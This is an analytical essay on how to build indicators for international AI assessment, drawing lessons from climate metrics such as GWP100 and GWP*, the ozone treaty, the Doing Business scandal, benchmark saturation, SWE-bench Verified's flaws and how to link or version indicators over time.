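When the IPCC introduced the GWP in its first report, in 1990, it warned that there was no universally accepted method for combining all the relevant factors and that it had adopted a simple one "to illustrate the difficulties inherent in the concept", as *Improved calculation of warming-equivalent emissions for short-lived climate pollutants* notes. The IPCC report gave values for 20, 100 and 500 years as candidates for discussion and attached no special significance to any of them.

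A few years later, the governments that negotiated the Kyoto Protocol chose a 100-year horizon. The IPCC's values at the time gave methane a weight of 56 over 20 years, 21 over 100 and 6.5 over 500, according to three IPCC vice-chairs' slides for the 2023 workshop. Methane would have counted for nearly three times as much in every country's accounts if the governments had chosen 20 years, and less than a third as much if they had chosen 500.

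In 2007 the IPCC still recommended the GWP for long-lived gases, despite several known shortcomings. A 2009 meeting of its experts concluded that the GWP was not designed for a particular policy goal, and that the choice of horizon involves value judgements. The fifth and sixth assessments recommended no metric, because the right one depends on what a government wants to compare and why. But at their 2018 climate summit, governments required all countries to report their total emissions using the 100-year GWP (GWP100), and allowed them to report other metrics in addition, according to *Updated Global Warming Potentials and Radiative Efficiencies of Halocarbons*.

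Scientists printed the number to show how hard the problem was, but it became a legal unit, and the warning beside it had no legal force. AI assessors who publish a provisional figure should expect it to be adopted in a similar way if it is the only one available.

### Objections and alternatives

The main scientific objection is that the GWP treats two different kinds of pollution alike. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so temperatures keep rising for as long as people emit it. If methane emissions stay constant, natural removal catches up with them and most of the warming levels off after a few decades. The IPCC reports that GWP100 overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of three to four, and understates the effect of a new source by a factor of four to five over its first 20 years.

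These errors affect both offsets and national targets. Suppose a company emits methane it had promised to avoid and pays someone else to remove the "equivalent" carbon dioxide. Its accounts balance, but *Ensuring that offsets and other internationally transferred mitigation outcomes contribute effectively* finds that the swap raises global temperature for about 45 years and lowers it afterwards. If a country's target gives only a combined total for all greenhouse gases, nobody can tell how much of the cut will be methane. For pathways with an even chance of staying below 2°C, the IPCC puts the resulting ambiguity in warming at up to 0.17°C, about a fifth of the remaining warming on those pathways.

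One alternative, the *global temperature-change potential* (GTP), compares how much warmer each gas makes the planet in a chosen year, instead of summing its effect up to that year. Because most of the methane has gone by then, its weight is 13.2 after 50 years and 7.5 after 100. Depending on the metric and the horizon, a tonne of fossil methane can therefore count as 7.5 to 82.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

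Another alternative, called GWP*, deals with the difference between the gases directly by giving most weight to changes in methane emissions. Lynch, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Demonstrating GWP*, use this version:

carbon dioxide equivalent = (4 × methane emissions now − 3.75 × methane emissions 20 years ago) × GWP100

The table applies it to three invented countries whose methane comes from cattle, using a GWP100 of 27. All figures are in millions of tonnes a year.

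| Country | Methane 20 years ago | Methane now | Equivalent under GWP100 | Equivalent under GWP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady herd | 4 | 4 | 108 | 27 |
| Shrinking herd | 4 | 3 | 81 | −81 |
| New herd | 0 | 3 | 81 | 324 |

GWP* describes temperature better. The warming from the shrinking herd does decline, and the new herd adds a lot of warming. Under GWP*, a herd's CO2 equivalent is zero if its emissions fall by about 6% in 20 years, or 0.3% a year, the rate at which IPCC scientists say methane stops causing further warming.

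GWP* is much harder to defend as a basis for sharing out effort. The last two countries emit the same amount of methane today, but under GWP* one may claim to be removing carbon dioxide, while the other, which may well be poorer, is held responsible for four times the emissions GWP100 would assign it. The UNFCCC report explains this by distinguishing *marginal* warming, which is what an emission causes compared with not emitting at all, from *additional* warming, which is what it causes on top of the level already reached. A country with a large, slowly shrinking herd causes no additional warming, but the planet would be cooler without the herd. Öko-Institut's *Metrics for methane emissions* objects that even a country with a negative GWP* may still emit a great deal, which makes the metric hard to use for planning cuts.

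The choice of metric also determines what "net zero" means. To balance its methane, the country with the steady herd would have to remove 108 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year under GWP100 and 27 million under GWP*. If the whole world reached net zero and stayed there, temperatures would fall under the GWP100 definition and stay roughly level under the GWP* definition, according to *Implications of possible interpretations of ‘greenhouse gas balance’ in the Paris Agreement*.

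A simpler proposal keeps the GWP but reports it over both 20 and 100 years. Ilissa Ocko of the Environmental Defense Fund and her co-authors want every figure to include both values, as a blood pressure reading does (Environmental Defense Fund's *Paper Proposes Two-Value Reporting Standard for Global Warming Potential*). Methane would be 82.5/29.8, and a minister could see that the case for plugging the leaks depends on the time horizon. The two values can't be used to settle whether a country has met a target, because it may pass on one and fail on the other. Separate pathways for each gas lose even less information, and the IPCC says countries could use them to make clear how their targets affect temperature.

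### The case for keeping GWP100

The case for GWP100 is nonetheless quite strong. Tanaka, Boucher and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-effective implementation of the Paris Agreement using flexible greenhouse gas metrics*, looked for the methane weights that would minimise the total cost of limiting warming. The best weight changes over time, but GWP100 approximates it well for the coming decades. IPCC authors told the 2023 workshop that, for limits of 2°C or lower, pathways based on GWP100 come within a few per cent of the lowest global cost.

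It does so partly by accident. In theory, a GTP whose horizon shrinks as the year of peak temperature approaches would fit the problem better, but its values for the next few decades happen to be of the same order as GWP100's. Companies can also eliminate a large share of methane emissions cheaply, while some emissions, especially from farming, will remain even at a very high price, so a moderate change in methane's weight has little effect on what emitters do. Sarofim and Giordano describe a model study in which costs under the 20-year and 100-year GWPs were within 4% of each other, and costs under the 500-year GWP were 18% higher.

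Those results cover little besides cost, and Sarofim and Giordano caution that the design of such a test can strongly influence its result. At the workshop, Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the IPCC's work on physical science, noted that methane also produces ozone, which affects health and plant growth, and that carbon dioxide acidifies the ocean. Analyses of cost alone don't fully account for these effects.

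The other argument for GWP100 is that changing the metric changes the targets. A government that kept its net-zero pledge but switched to GWP* would be committing to a different temperature outcome. Governments would have to renegotiate their targets along with the unit, and every emitter would know in advance whether it stood to gain. AI bodies should weigh this before they publish a unit, because they can still switch easily.

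### Why ozone was easier

The *ozone depletion potential* has the same form as the GWP but has caused far less dispute. It is the ozone loss that a kilogram of a gas causes, divided by the loss from a kilogram of CFC-11, a chemical that manufacturers used in foams and refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, gives CFC-11 a value of 1. Halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers, has a value of 10, and the refrigerant HCFC-22 has a value of 0.055.

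The usual definition of ozone depletion potential adds up the damage over a gas's whole life, so nobody has to choose a time horizon *H*. That works because CFC-11, the reference gas, eventually disappears. Gillenwater and Benchimol (2024), in *Which methane GWP value do I use?*, contrast it with carbon dioxide, of which 15 to 40% remains after a thousand years. With an endless horizon, almost any short-lived gas would look negligible beside carbon dioxide. Researchers can also calculate ozone depletion potentials over shorter periods, which makes short-lived gases look worse, but the whole-life calculation gave negotiators a natural default.

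The treaty also relied less on the number. It addressed one kind of damage, while a GWP is used as a proxy for temperature, sea level and economic cost at once. The treaty put the chemicals into separate groups, each with its own limits, so countries could trade one gas for another only within a group. It was also meant to phase out most of them, so the exact weights mattered only temporarily, whereas farming is not expected to stop emitting methane.

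### Training compute as a common unit

AI's nearest counterpart to the carbon dioxide equivalent is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know it before they release a model, and it applies to models of every kind. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises governments to prepare to change both the threshold's value and the metric itself.

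A threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look, but a measure in a common unit has to be proportional to something people care about. The GWP meets this requirement, within limits, because every greenhouse gas acts on the same energy balance, so an amount of methane can be expressed as the amount of carbon dioxide that has the same effect. A biased hiring tool, a fake nude picture and a cyberattack have no such effect in common, so an equivalent formula for AI would have nothing to put in its numerator.

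Compute is also an unstable guide to ability. If better methods halved the operations needed for a given ability each year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 would match one trained with 8 × 10^25 in 2023. By comparison, climate scientists' revisions of methane's GWP have stayed within its uncertainty of about 40%. Developers can also use little compute to give a small model much of a large one's ability, by training it on the large model's answers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by what a model can do, with no fixed threshold for compute.

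### How an index can reverse a ranking

If its indicators have no common unit, a body that wants one figure has to build an index. It scales the indicators so that it can combine staff numbers with percentages, gives each one a weight, and combines them. The Epoch Capabilities Index derives how much each test counts from the pattern of scores, but for most indices the designers choose the weights.

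A common way to scale is to set the lowest country at 0 and the highest at 100:

scaled score = 100 × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Scaling each indicator from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest makes a country's score depend on which others are in the sample. Suppose country X has 100 people testing AI systems and reports 20% of its serious incidents. Country Y has 60 testers and reports 30%, and country Z has no testers and reports no incidents. X scores 100 for testing and 67 for reporting, an average of 83. Y scores 60 and 100, an average of 80, so X leads. The next year a fourth country joins, with 400 testers and a reporting rate of 25%. The testing scores fall to 25 for X and 15 for Y, and their averages to 46 and 58. Y now leads, although neither country's figures have changed. Fixing the end points of the scale in advance would prevent this.

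The method used to combine indicators can also reverse a ranking. In the next table, country A has thorough AI laws, hardly any incident reporting and a middling research programme, while country B is mediocre in all three areas.

| Country | Laws | Incident reporting | Research | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 50 | 50 | about 36 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

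The arithmetic mean adds the three scores and divides by three, which puts A ahead by 50 to 45. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, which gives A about 36 (the cube root of 45,000) and puts B ahead.

With an arithmetic mean, ten extra points on laws fully offset ten fewer on reporting. With a geometric mean, proportional changes matter, so raising A's reporting score from 10 to 11 helps it more than raising its laws score from 90 to 98. The right choice depends on whether good laws can make up for not knowing what goes wrong. The choice of weights depends on the same judgement. If incident reporting counts for more than about 1.4 times as much as each of the other indicators, B leads on the arithmetic mean too. Missing data need extra care with a geometric mean, because a blank entered as zero makes the whole score zero.

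An honest index maker would publish the rankings under several defensible sets of weights. If an entry ranked anywhere from third to twelfth, readers would see that its exact place depends on the weights. Such ranges make poor headlines, so index makers have little reason to publish them.

### Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business report scored up to 190 economies on how easily a firm could do things such as start up, get permits and pay taxes, and averaged the topics with equal weights. Governments set up teams to improve their rank. Some cut pointless paperwork, which was a real success for the indicator, but officials could also target the specific rules that the Bank measured.

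The Bank suspended the report in 2020 after finding irregularities in its data, and ended it in September 2021. An investigation by the law firm WilmerHale found that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior officials, so that China ranked 78th instead of 85th. A few changed answers were enough to move it seven places because economies in the middle of such a table have similar scores.

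A dashboard would not have made the data in the World Bank's Doing Business index reliable, but it would have made cheating less rewarding, because a government gets no front-page headline for a better score on one topic, such as contract enforcement. The index's successor, Business Ready, publishes scores by topic without an overall ranking.

### Second overall, and guessing 59% of the time

A composite index can hide differences between AI models that matter to buyers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines its results into an Intelligence Index. In September it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score, although Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. On a test of reading long professional documents, the firm found that Astra met every criterion on 33.2% of the tasks and Fable on 26.2%.

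The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. Its November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall and gave it a rate of 59% at maximum effort. Gemini 4 Carbon led the index in October with a rate of 11% at high effort, so a model doesn't need to guess often to rank high. The different dates and effort settings can't explain all of the 48-point gap between the two models.

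How much does the guessing matter? Suppose, for illustration, that one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another answers 50 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest. The first gives about 24 wrong answers and the second between five and six. If a wrong answer costs nothing, the first model is better. Give each wrong answer a penalty of *p* points and the two scores are

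60 − 23.6*p* and 50 − 5.5*p*

The two models score equally when the penalty *p* is about 0.55. Someone who checks every answer can set *p* near zero. For a nurse looking up a dose in a hurry, a confident error might be many times worse than "I don't know", so the second model is clearly the better choice. A general index with one value of *p* cannot be right for both users.

An overall score also dilutes each of its components. The Decoder reported that version 4.0 of the index gave equal weight to four categories: agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general. If a test of guessing made up a quarter of one category, it would count for a sixteenth of the total. A model that scored 48 points lower on that test would lose 3 points overall, more than the two points that separated first place from third in that version. But it could make up the loss by scoring about 3 points higher on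 everything else, and a reader who saw only the total couldn't tell that this had happened.

### A dashboard of governance readiness

The November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, tries to measure how well 24 countries are prepared to govern frontier AI. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge lead the programme behind it. Its framework has six main indicators, such as verification and compliance, divided into 22 secondary and 130 tertiary indicators. This structure resembles that of a composite index, but the report doesn't combine the results into country scores or rankings. That was probably wise, because most of the writing group works at Chinese institutions and the sample includes both China and the United States, so either country's place in a ranking would have overshadowed the other findings.

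Each tertiary indicator is a yes-or-no question about a fact, such as whether a national AI strategy exists. The researchers then apply conditions to the answers to place a country in one of five tiers (S, A, B, C or D) on each secondary indicator. They don't add up the yeses, which avoids one strength hiding a weakness, but the conditions still depend on judgements about what matters.

The indicator for laws and policies gives more weight to enforcement than to written rules. A country gets a B if it has a comprehensive AI law, duties for general-purpose models, rules on synthetic content, a national strategy and an ethics code, but has never acted against a specific product. A country with one binding rule for one sector and one investigation of one product gets an A. This is a reasonable choice, but a reader of the summary chart would not guess that the country with the A has far fewer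 rules.

The chart gives the share of assessments in the top two tiers, from 51% for institutions and organisation down to 27% for accountability. All countries and indicators count equally, so Ethiopia has the same weight as the United States. EU regulations that apply directly count separately for France, Germany and Italy. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, which penalises governments that publish little. The report states these rules, so a careful reader can allow for them. The researchers chose not to rank countries, but the report shows each country's tiers, so a journalist could produce a ranking by giving four points for an S and three for an A and adding them up.

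### When a dashboard fails

A dashboard can fail when the body that knows the data doesn't explain how the parts fit together, which leaves somebody who knows less to do it. This is more likely when there are too many numbers. The readiness framework yields 22 × 24 = 528 tiers from over 3,000 yes-or-no answers, and no minister will read them. Staff will pick out a few, and their choice will matter as much as the weights in a composite index would have.

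The other danger is selective quotation, which can happen without dishonesty. OpenAI could truthfully advertise its second place in November, and a competitor could truthfully advertise the 59%. In September, the same test supported opposite accounts of the earlier Astra. Its hallucination rate of 51% was a large improvement on the previous OpenAI model's 92%, but it still guessed on about half of the questions it couldn't answer.

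Chance also produces material. Suppose a dashboard has 22 independent indicators, none of which has really changed since last year, and that each has a 5% chance of showing a misleading improvement. The probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^22 ≈ 68%

so in two years out of three a government will find something to celebrate. If it is just as likely that an indicator shows a misleading decline, its opponents will usually find something too.

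An assessment body can limit the front page to six or eight indicators, name them before the data come in, and put the rest in an annex. As with the two-value GWP, it can always report certain numbers in pairs in its own text: time horizons at 50% and 80% success, correct answers and wrong guesses, total electricity and electricity per request. Journalists will still quote one number without the other, but the sentence they take it from will contain both. The body can also combine numbers that measure the same effect, as the ozone treaty did within its groups of gases. Electricity use, for example, can be added up across companies. A total for "AI risk" would require deciding how many frauds count as much as one suicide. If a government needs such a weighting to divide its budget, it should set the weighting itself and publish it.

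## Replacing an indicator without breaking the record

A front page of six or eight indicators becomes more useful each year the indicators stay the same, because readers can see how the results have changed. Keeping electricity use or youth employment on that page mostly takes discipline. But tests of AI capability stop distinguishing between systems within a year or two whatever the assessment body does, and the body then has to choose between keeping the old test and adopting a new one with no history.

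### How fast the tests wear out

The first chart in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* plots the best published scores on three tests. The last column of the table below adds newer results.

| Test | Starting score | Score in the Panel's report | Newest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 36% (2023) | around 95% | 96.0% |
| FrontierMath | 19% (January 2025) | 88% (2026) | 98% on its hardest tier |
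| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 45% (16 months later) | 55.5%, or 65.0% with tools |

The 98% comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model. Vellum, a software company, lists the 96.0% for the same model and the 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The 55.5% is the older Claude Fable 5's score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page. Of the three tests, only Humanity's Last Exam still leaves much room for scores to rise.

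Extending the Panel's line for that test from 45% to 65% would be wrong. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that people often confuse scores from the full test with those from its text-only part, and that many leaderboards leave out models that use tools. A series has to keep both the questions and these conditions constant.

Whether a test can still measure progress can depend on the conditions under which it is run. ARC-AGI-3 puts AI agents into unfamiliar games without instructions. When it launched in 2026, every leading system scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The test has almost no room left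 to measure progress with OpenAI's software, but more than a third of its range remains with the standard software.

### When a test counts as saturated

An assessment body needs a rule for deciding that a test no longer separates the best systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose one. They collected 60 text-based tests that developers use in their own reports or that researchers cite often, and took the five best scores on each. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores (*s*₁ and *s*₅, as fractions) with the noise expected from a test of *n* questions:

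noise = √( (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) ÷ √*n* )

saturation = e^(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) ÷ noise)²)

The result is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and near 0 when the gap is large. If the five best models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, score between 93% and 96%, the gap is 3 percentage points and the noise is about 8.6, so the saturation is 0.88.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests had high saturation (0.7 or more). The share was already 43% among tests less than two years old, and it was 55% among those more than five years old. That difference is not statistically significant on its own, but age remained one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues allowed for other properties. The other was size. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula, since more questions mean less noise.

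The count of 29 also depends on a choice in the formula. Statisticians normally divide by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few huge tests don't dominate. With *n* itself, the noise in the GPQA example falls to 2.3 points and the saturation to 0.18, which they would classify as low. When they switched to *n* for all 60 tests, only 18% stayed in the same category, though the order of the tests hardly changed. The index is therefore better for showing which of a body's tests will saturate first than for claiming that half of all tests already have. The body could still use a cut-off if it fixes the formula before it sees the scores.

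A saturated test may still be useful. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried to predict how models would do on hard questions from the way they had solved easy ones. A language model compared pairs of correct answers and judged which came from the more capable system. Across 16 models, this cut the prediction error to about a fifth of what scores alone gave. The method could help an assessment body that has no replacement test ready, but it did no better than scores alone in four of ten periods for mathematics and science. It also underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, which is a serious weakness because detecting new kinds of model is the most important use of a yearly assessment. In coding, cybersecurity and science, the method did three to four times worse without the models' written reasoning, which companies often keep hidden.

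### How SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of programming ability for about 18 months. It has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the problem report and the code, and must write a fix that passes automatic checks the model never sees. OpenAI released the test in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version to remove faulty ones. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

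OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) blamed faults in the test. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. About a third of the audited tasks had checks that demanded a detail the problem report doesn't require. In one case, the checks look for a function name that the report never mentions. Another 19% checked for features that the report doesn't describe.

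The 59.4% applies only to tasks that models often failed, but it still amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. A model that had no prior knowledge of the answers would therefore have struggled to score much above 84%. The best models were at 81%, so much of the plateau probably came from the test.

Memorised answers, by contrast, had raised scores. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited part of one fix when given only the task's ID. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, which added six points to its score. The final score therefore left out some right answers that the checks had rejected and included some that the model may have remembered, and nobody could separate the two effects.

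OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, on which it had found less memorisation. OpenAI competes on these tests, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it named faulty tasks and published models' answers so that others could check them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still publishes results under the label "Flawed". An assessment body could do the same with a retired indicator, since deleting it would make earlier editions harder to understand.

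### Making the change

When the body adopts an indicator, it should publish the conditions for retiring it. For a test, these might be saturation above 0.7 in two successive editions, an audit that finds faults in more than a tenth of the tasks, or evidence that models have memorised answers. If the body decides case by case, people will suspect that it dropped an indicator because a government or company disliked the result. Akhtar and colleagues give test designers similar advice.

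The new measure has to start before the old one ends, so that both cover the same systems for at least one edition. Suppose a body tracks how long a task, in human working time, the best AI system can complete. When it replaces its tasks in 2025, it runs that year's best system on both the old and new sets.

| Best system of | Old tasks | New tasks | Linked series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40 minutes | not run | 60 minutes |
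| 2025 | 120 minutes | 180 minutes | 180 minutes |
| 2026 | not run | 720 minutes | 720 minutes |

The link is the ratio of the two results for 2025, 180 ÷ 120 = 1.5. Multiplying the 2024 figure by 1.5 gives 60 minutes, so task length grew 12-fold in two years. Placing the new numbers directly after the old ones would show 18-fold growth, from 40 to 720 minutes, but a third of that apparent growth comes from the change of tasks.

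If the 2025 system scored too high on the new tasks by chance and should have scored 150 minutes, the correct link would be 1.25, the 2024 figure 50 minutes and the growth 14.4-fold. Every value before the change would then be 20% too high, and good data from later years would not correct it. A body that replaces its tasks every two years will make three links in six years. If each is 20% off in the same direction, the earliest values end up 73% too high (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the typical total error is nearer 37%.

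Running more systems on both sets reduces the random error in the average, and using four roughly halves it compared with one. But if developers have trained their newest models on tasks like the old ones, those models' scores on the old set are all inflated. The link then comes out too small, the early values get too little correction, and growth looks faster than it was. The overlap should therefore include some older systems, built before developers began training on such tasks. Open-weight models are the easiest to rerun because anyone can store them, while companies withdraw other old models from service.

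Multiplying old scores by a fixed ratio doesn't work for percentages, because the result can exceed 100%. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, and Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, compares some results from before and after. On the hardest tier, GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5%, a ratio of about two, while a Google system rose from 48% to 75.6%, a ratio of 1.6. Applying GPT-5.5's ratio to any old score above 49% would give more than 100%. An S-shaped curve like the one in the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps converted scores below 100%.

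The same figures suggest that score differences in an overlap may reflect more than the change of questions. Digital Applied attributes GPT-5.5's gain mostly to the corrections. But Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in that tier and removed seven, so a model that had solved 17 of the 48 private problems could reach 29 of 41 (71%) by solving every corrected one. Either GPT-5.5 solved all 12, or luck and different settings also helped.

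### Recomputing and numbering

If old systems or their answers are still available, evaluators can recompute the scores instead of estimating them by linking. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records how Epoch AI handled two faulty problems in January 2026. In one, the automatic marker was wrong, so Epoch AI could mark the models' stored answers again. In the other, the question was wrong, so it ran the corrected question, but only on models that had scored above 10% on that tier. Skipping the weakest models saves money and makes little difference to the scores, since they would probably have failed anyway.

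A partial rerun is harder to justify when the testing conditions change. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with and reran only some recent strong ones. Older models kept scores from the tighter limit, so the early part of the curve may be too low. When Epoch AI upgraded its software for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Its default graph now starts at the new version, which shortens the history but avoids a false jump. A body with no overlap between two measures should also start its graph at the new one, or leave a visible gap in the line.

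Each change needs a version number and a note on how it affected scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states that 42% of the original problems had errors, gives the number corrected and removed in each part, and links to the old version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models rank similarly on the new version but that all scores are higher.

The Panel's FrontierMath line shows why the version number matters. Of the 300 original problems in the part it charts, 128 had errors. If each error caused a correct answer to fail, even a model that solved every sound problem would have scored 57%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a record of 50% on the original version. The Panel's 88%, published 19 days after the correction, almost certainly comes from the corrected version. The Panel doesn't say which version produced the 19% for January 2025.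 If it was the original, part of the rise from 19% to 88% comes from correcting the test. A footnote with the version and date would have shown which one the Panel used.

### What climate treaties keep fixed

The IPCC updates its global warming potentials, which convert other gases into carbon dioxide equivalents, in each assessment, but climate treaties use the values from one named edition until governments agree to move to another. UNFCCC's *Common metrics* lists these decisions. The Kyoto Protocol's first period used the 1995 values, which count a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. Its second period used the 2007 values, which put methane at 25. Reporting under the Paris Agreement uses the fifth assessment's value of 28, although the IPCC published newer values in 2021.

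Changing a conversion factor partway through a record can make a cut in emissions look like a rise. For example, a country might cut its methane emissions from 4 million tonnes in its base year to 3.2 million now, a fall of 20%. If it converts the base year to carbon dioxide equivalent using the old factor of 21 and the current year using the new factor of 28, its emissions appear to rise by 7%, from 84 million tonnes to about 90 million. Using either factor for both years gives the correct 20% fall.

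In 2022, governments decided that all countries should use the values from the IPCC's fifth assessment by the end of 2024, and agreed to consider by 2028 whether to update them. A country that also reports another metric has to state the values it uses and the IPCC report they come from.

Climate policy loses little by fixing an edition because the science changes slowly. The treaty's value of 28 for methane is within 7% of both of the IPCC's current values. An AI assessment body that had fixed the 2023 version of a test would now be publishing scores near 100% for every leading system. Such a body can fix what the tasks are meant to measure, but not the tasks themselves. For task length, that means fixing the definition, the unit of human working time, the 50% and 80% success rates, and the rule for which systems count. The tasks, the software, and the list of models should change as needed.

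An indicator that governments write into a commitment needs more protection. Suppose they agree on extra oversight for any AI system that can complete 40-hour tasks half the time, and a new set of tasks then raises every result by half. A system previously measured at 27 hours would cross the threshold without having changed. The commitment should name the version of the indicator it relies on and a date for review. It should also say who converts the threshold when the tasks change, in this case to 60 hours, because a threshold tied to outdated tasks would stop working.

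### When developers train towards the measure

Publishing an indicator makes it lose its usefulness faster. A company whose model leads a chart in a UN report can advertise the fact, so it has a reason to prepare its models for tasks like those used in the chart, which need not involve cheating. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that repeated work towards a fixed test narrows the gaps between models even when nobody has seen the answers.

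A high score on a security test can partly reflect familiarity with known vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that it scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new version may also be harder, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a government that had read the 100% as a measure of the model's ability to exploit unfamiliar software would have greatly overestimated that ability.

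There are three common remedies, and each makes the measure harder for outsiders to check.

| Remedy | What it makes harder | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Training on the exact questions | The chance to find faulty or biased questions |
| Rotating tasks | Long practice on one set | A fixed yardstick, since every rotation needs a link |
| Measurement after release | Doing well only in tests | The underlying records, which companies hold |

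Private sets have the weakest record of the three. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests saturated about as much as public ones, though only four of the 60 tests they studied were private. FrontierMath kept all but 12 of its 350 problems private, and more than a third of its problems had errors that readers couldn't spot. Private sets are also seldom fully private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has all 290 private problems in the main part, with solutions to 237. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. In the hardest tier, it did better on the problems that OpenAI hadn't seen.

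Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests declined to run its verified evaluation of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed the foundation's private questions. When a test's owner is stricter about secrecy, the series is more likely to be missing an important model.

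Rotation lets outsiders see more, because a body can publish each set of tasks after retiring it. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test in effect rotates by removing problems. It consists of 68 public mathematical problems, none of which had a known solution in August 2026. Epoch AI plans to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. This approach is transparent and makes memorisation easy to detect, but the set can only shrink. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page, OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs in October solved many of the problems at once. Replacing solved problems also costs money. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that few organisations have invested enough in tests that require a model to carry out a task in a working environment, which developers can't simply memorise.

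Measurement after release is the hardest to game, since a company would have to improve what its model does for real users to score better. But outsiders depend on the company for the records, and users change what they ask for as models improve. This approach suits an indicator such as the share of delegated tasks that succeed, where an auditor could check a sample of the tasks without publishing it.

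An assessment body could use private tasks for its headline measure of capability, replace a third of them each year and publish the ones it removes. It could use the remaining two-thirds to link each edition to the next, and outsiders could check every question within three years.

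## Reporting agreement, disagreement and uncertainty

After an assessment body chooses its indicators, its members still have to agree on how to describe what they show. Experts can accept the same chart of task lengths but disagree about whether it means AI agents will soon do a programmer's job. What governments read depends heavily on who settles such disputes and how the writers express uncertainty.

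### Who settles the wording

Governments give final approval to the IPCC's summary for policymakers. Delegates from 195 member states go through it line by line and decide by consensus, so a single delegation can hold up a sentence. The scientists who wrote the chapters attend and can object to any change that contradicts the chapters, so a government can soften or delete a finding much more easily than it can falsify one. The scientists don't vote among themselves either. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, they work towards reasoned agreement over repeated meetings, can describe alternative interpretations where they don't reach it, and attach comments that record dissent.

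Approval is slow. In 2022 the session on the summary about cutting emissions took two weeks, at the end of a years-long cycle. But governments find it hard to disown a text that their own delegates approved. Pouget and colleagues see a particular risk that political interests dilute the findings where uncertainty is great, for example when scientists assign likelihoods to future scenarios. Much of what governments want to know about AI involves this kind of uncertainty.

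IPBES, the biodiversity panel, also has governments approve its summaries, though Pouget and colleagues describe the scrutiny as typically less detailed than the IPCC's. IPBES's rules also define approval as line-by-line agreement, so the difference is in practice. Its assessments take about three years, compared with six or seven for an IPCC cycle, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But many IPBES assessments cover narrower subjects, so looser approval can't explain all of the time saved.

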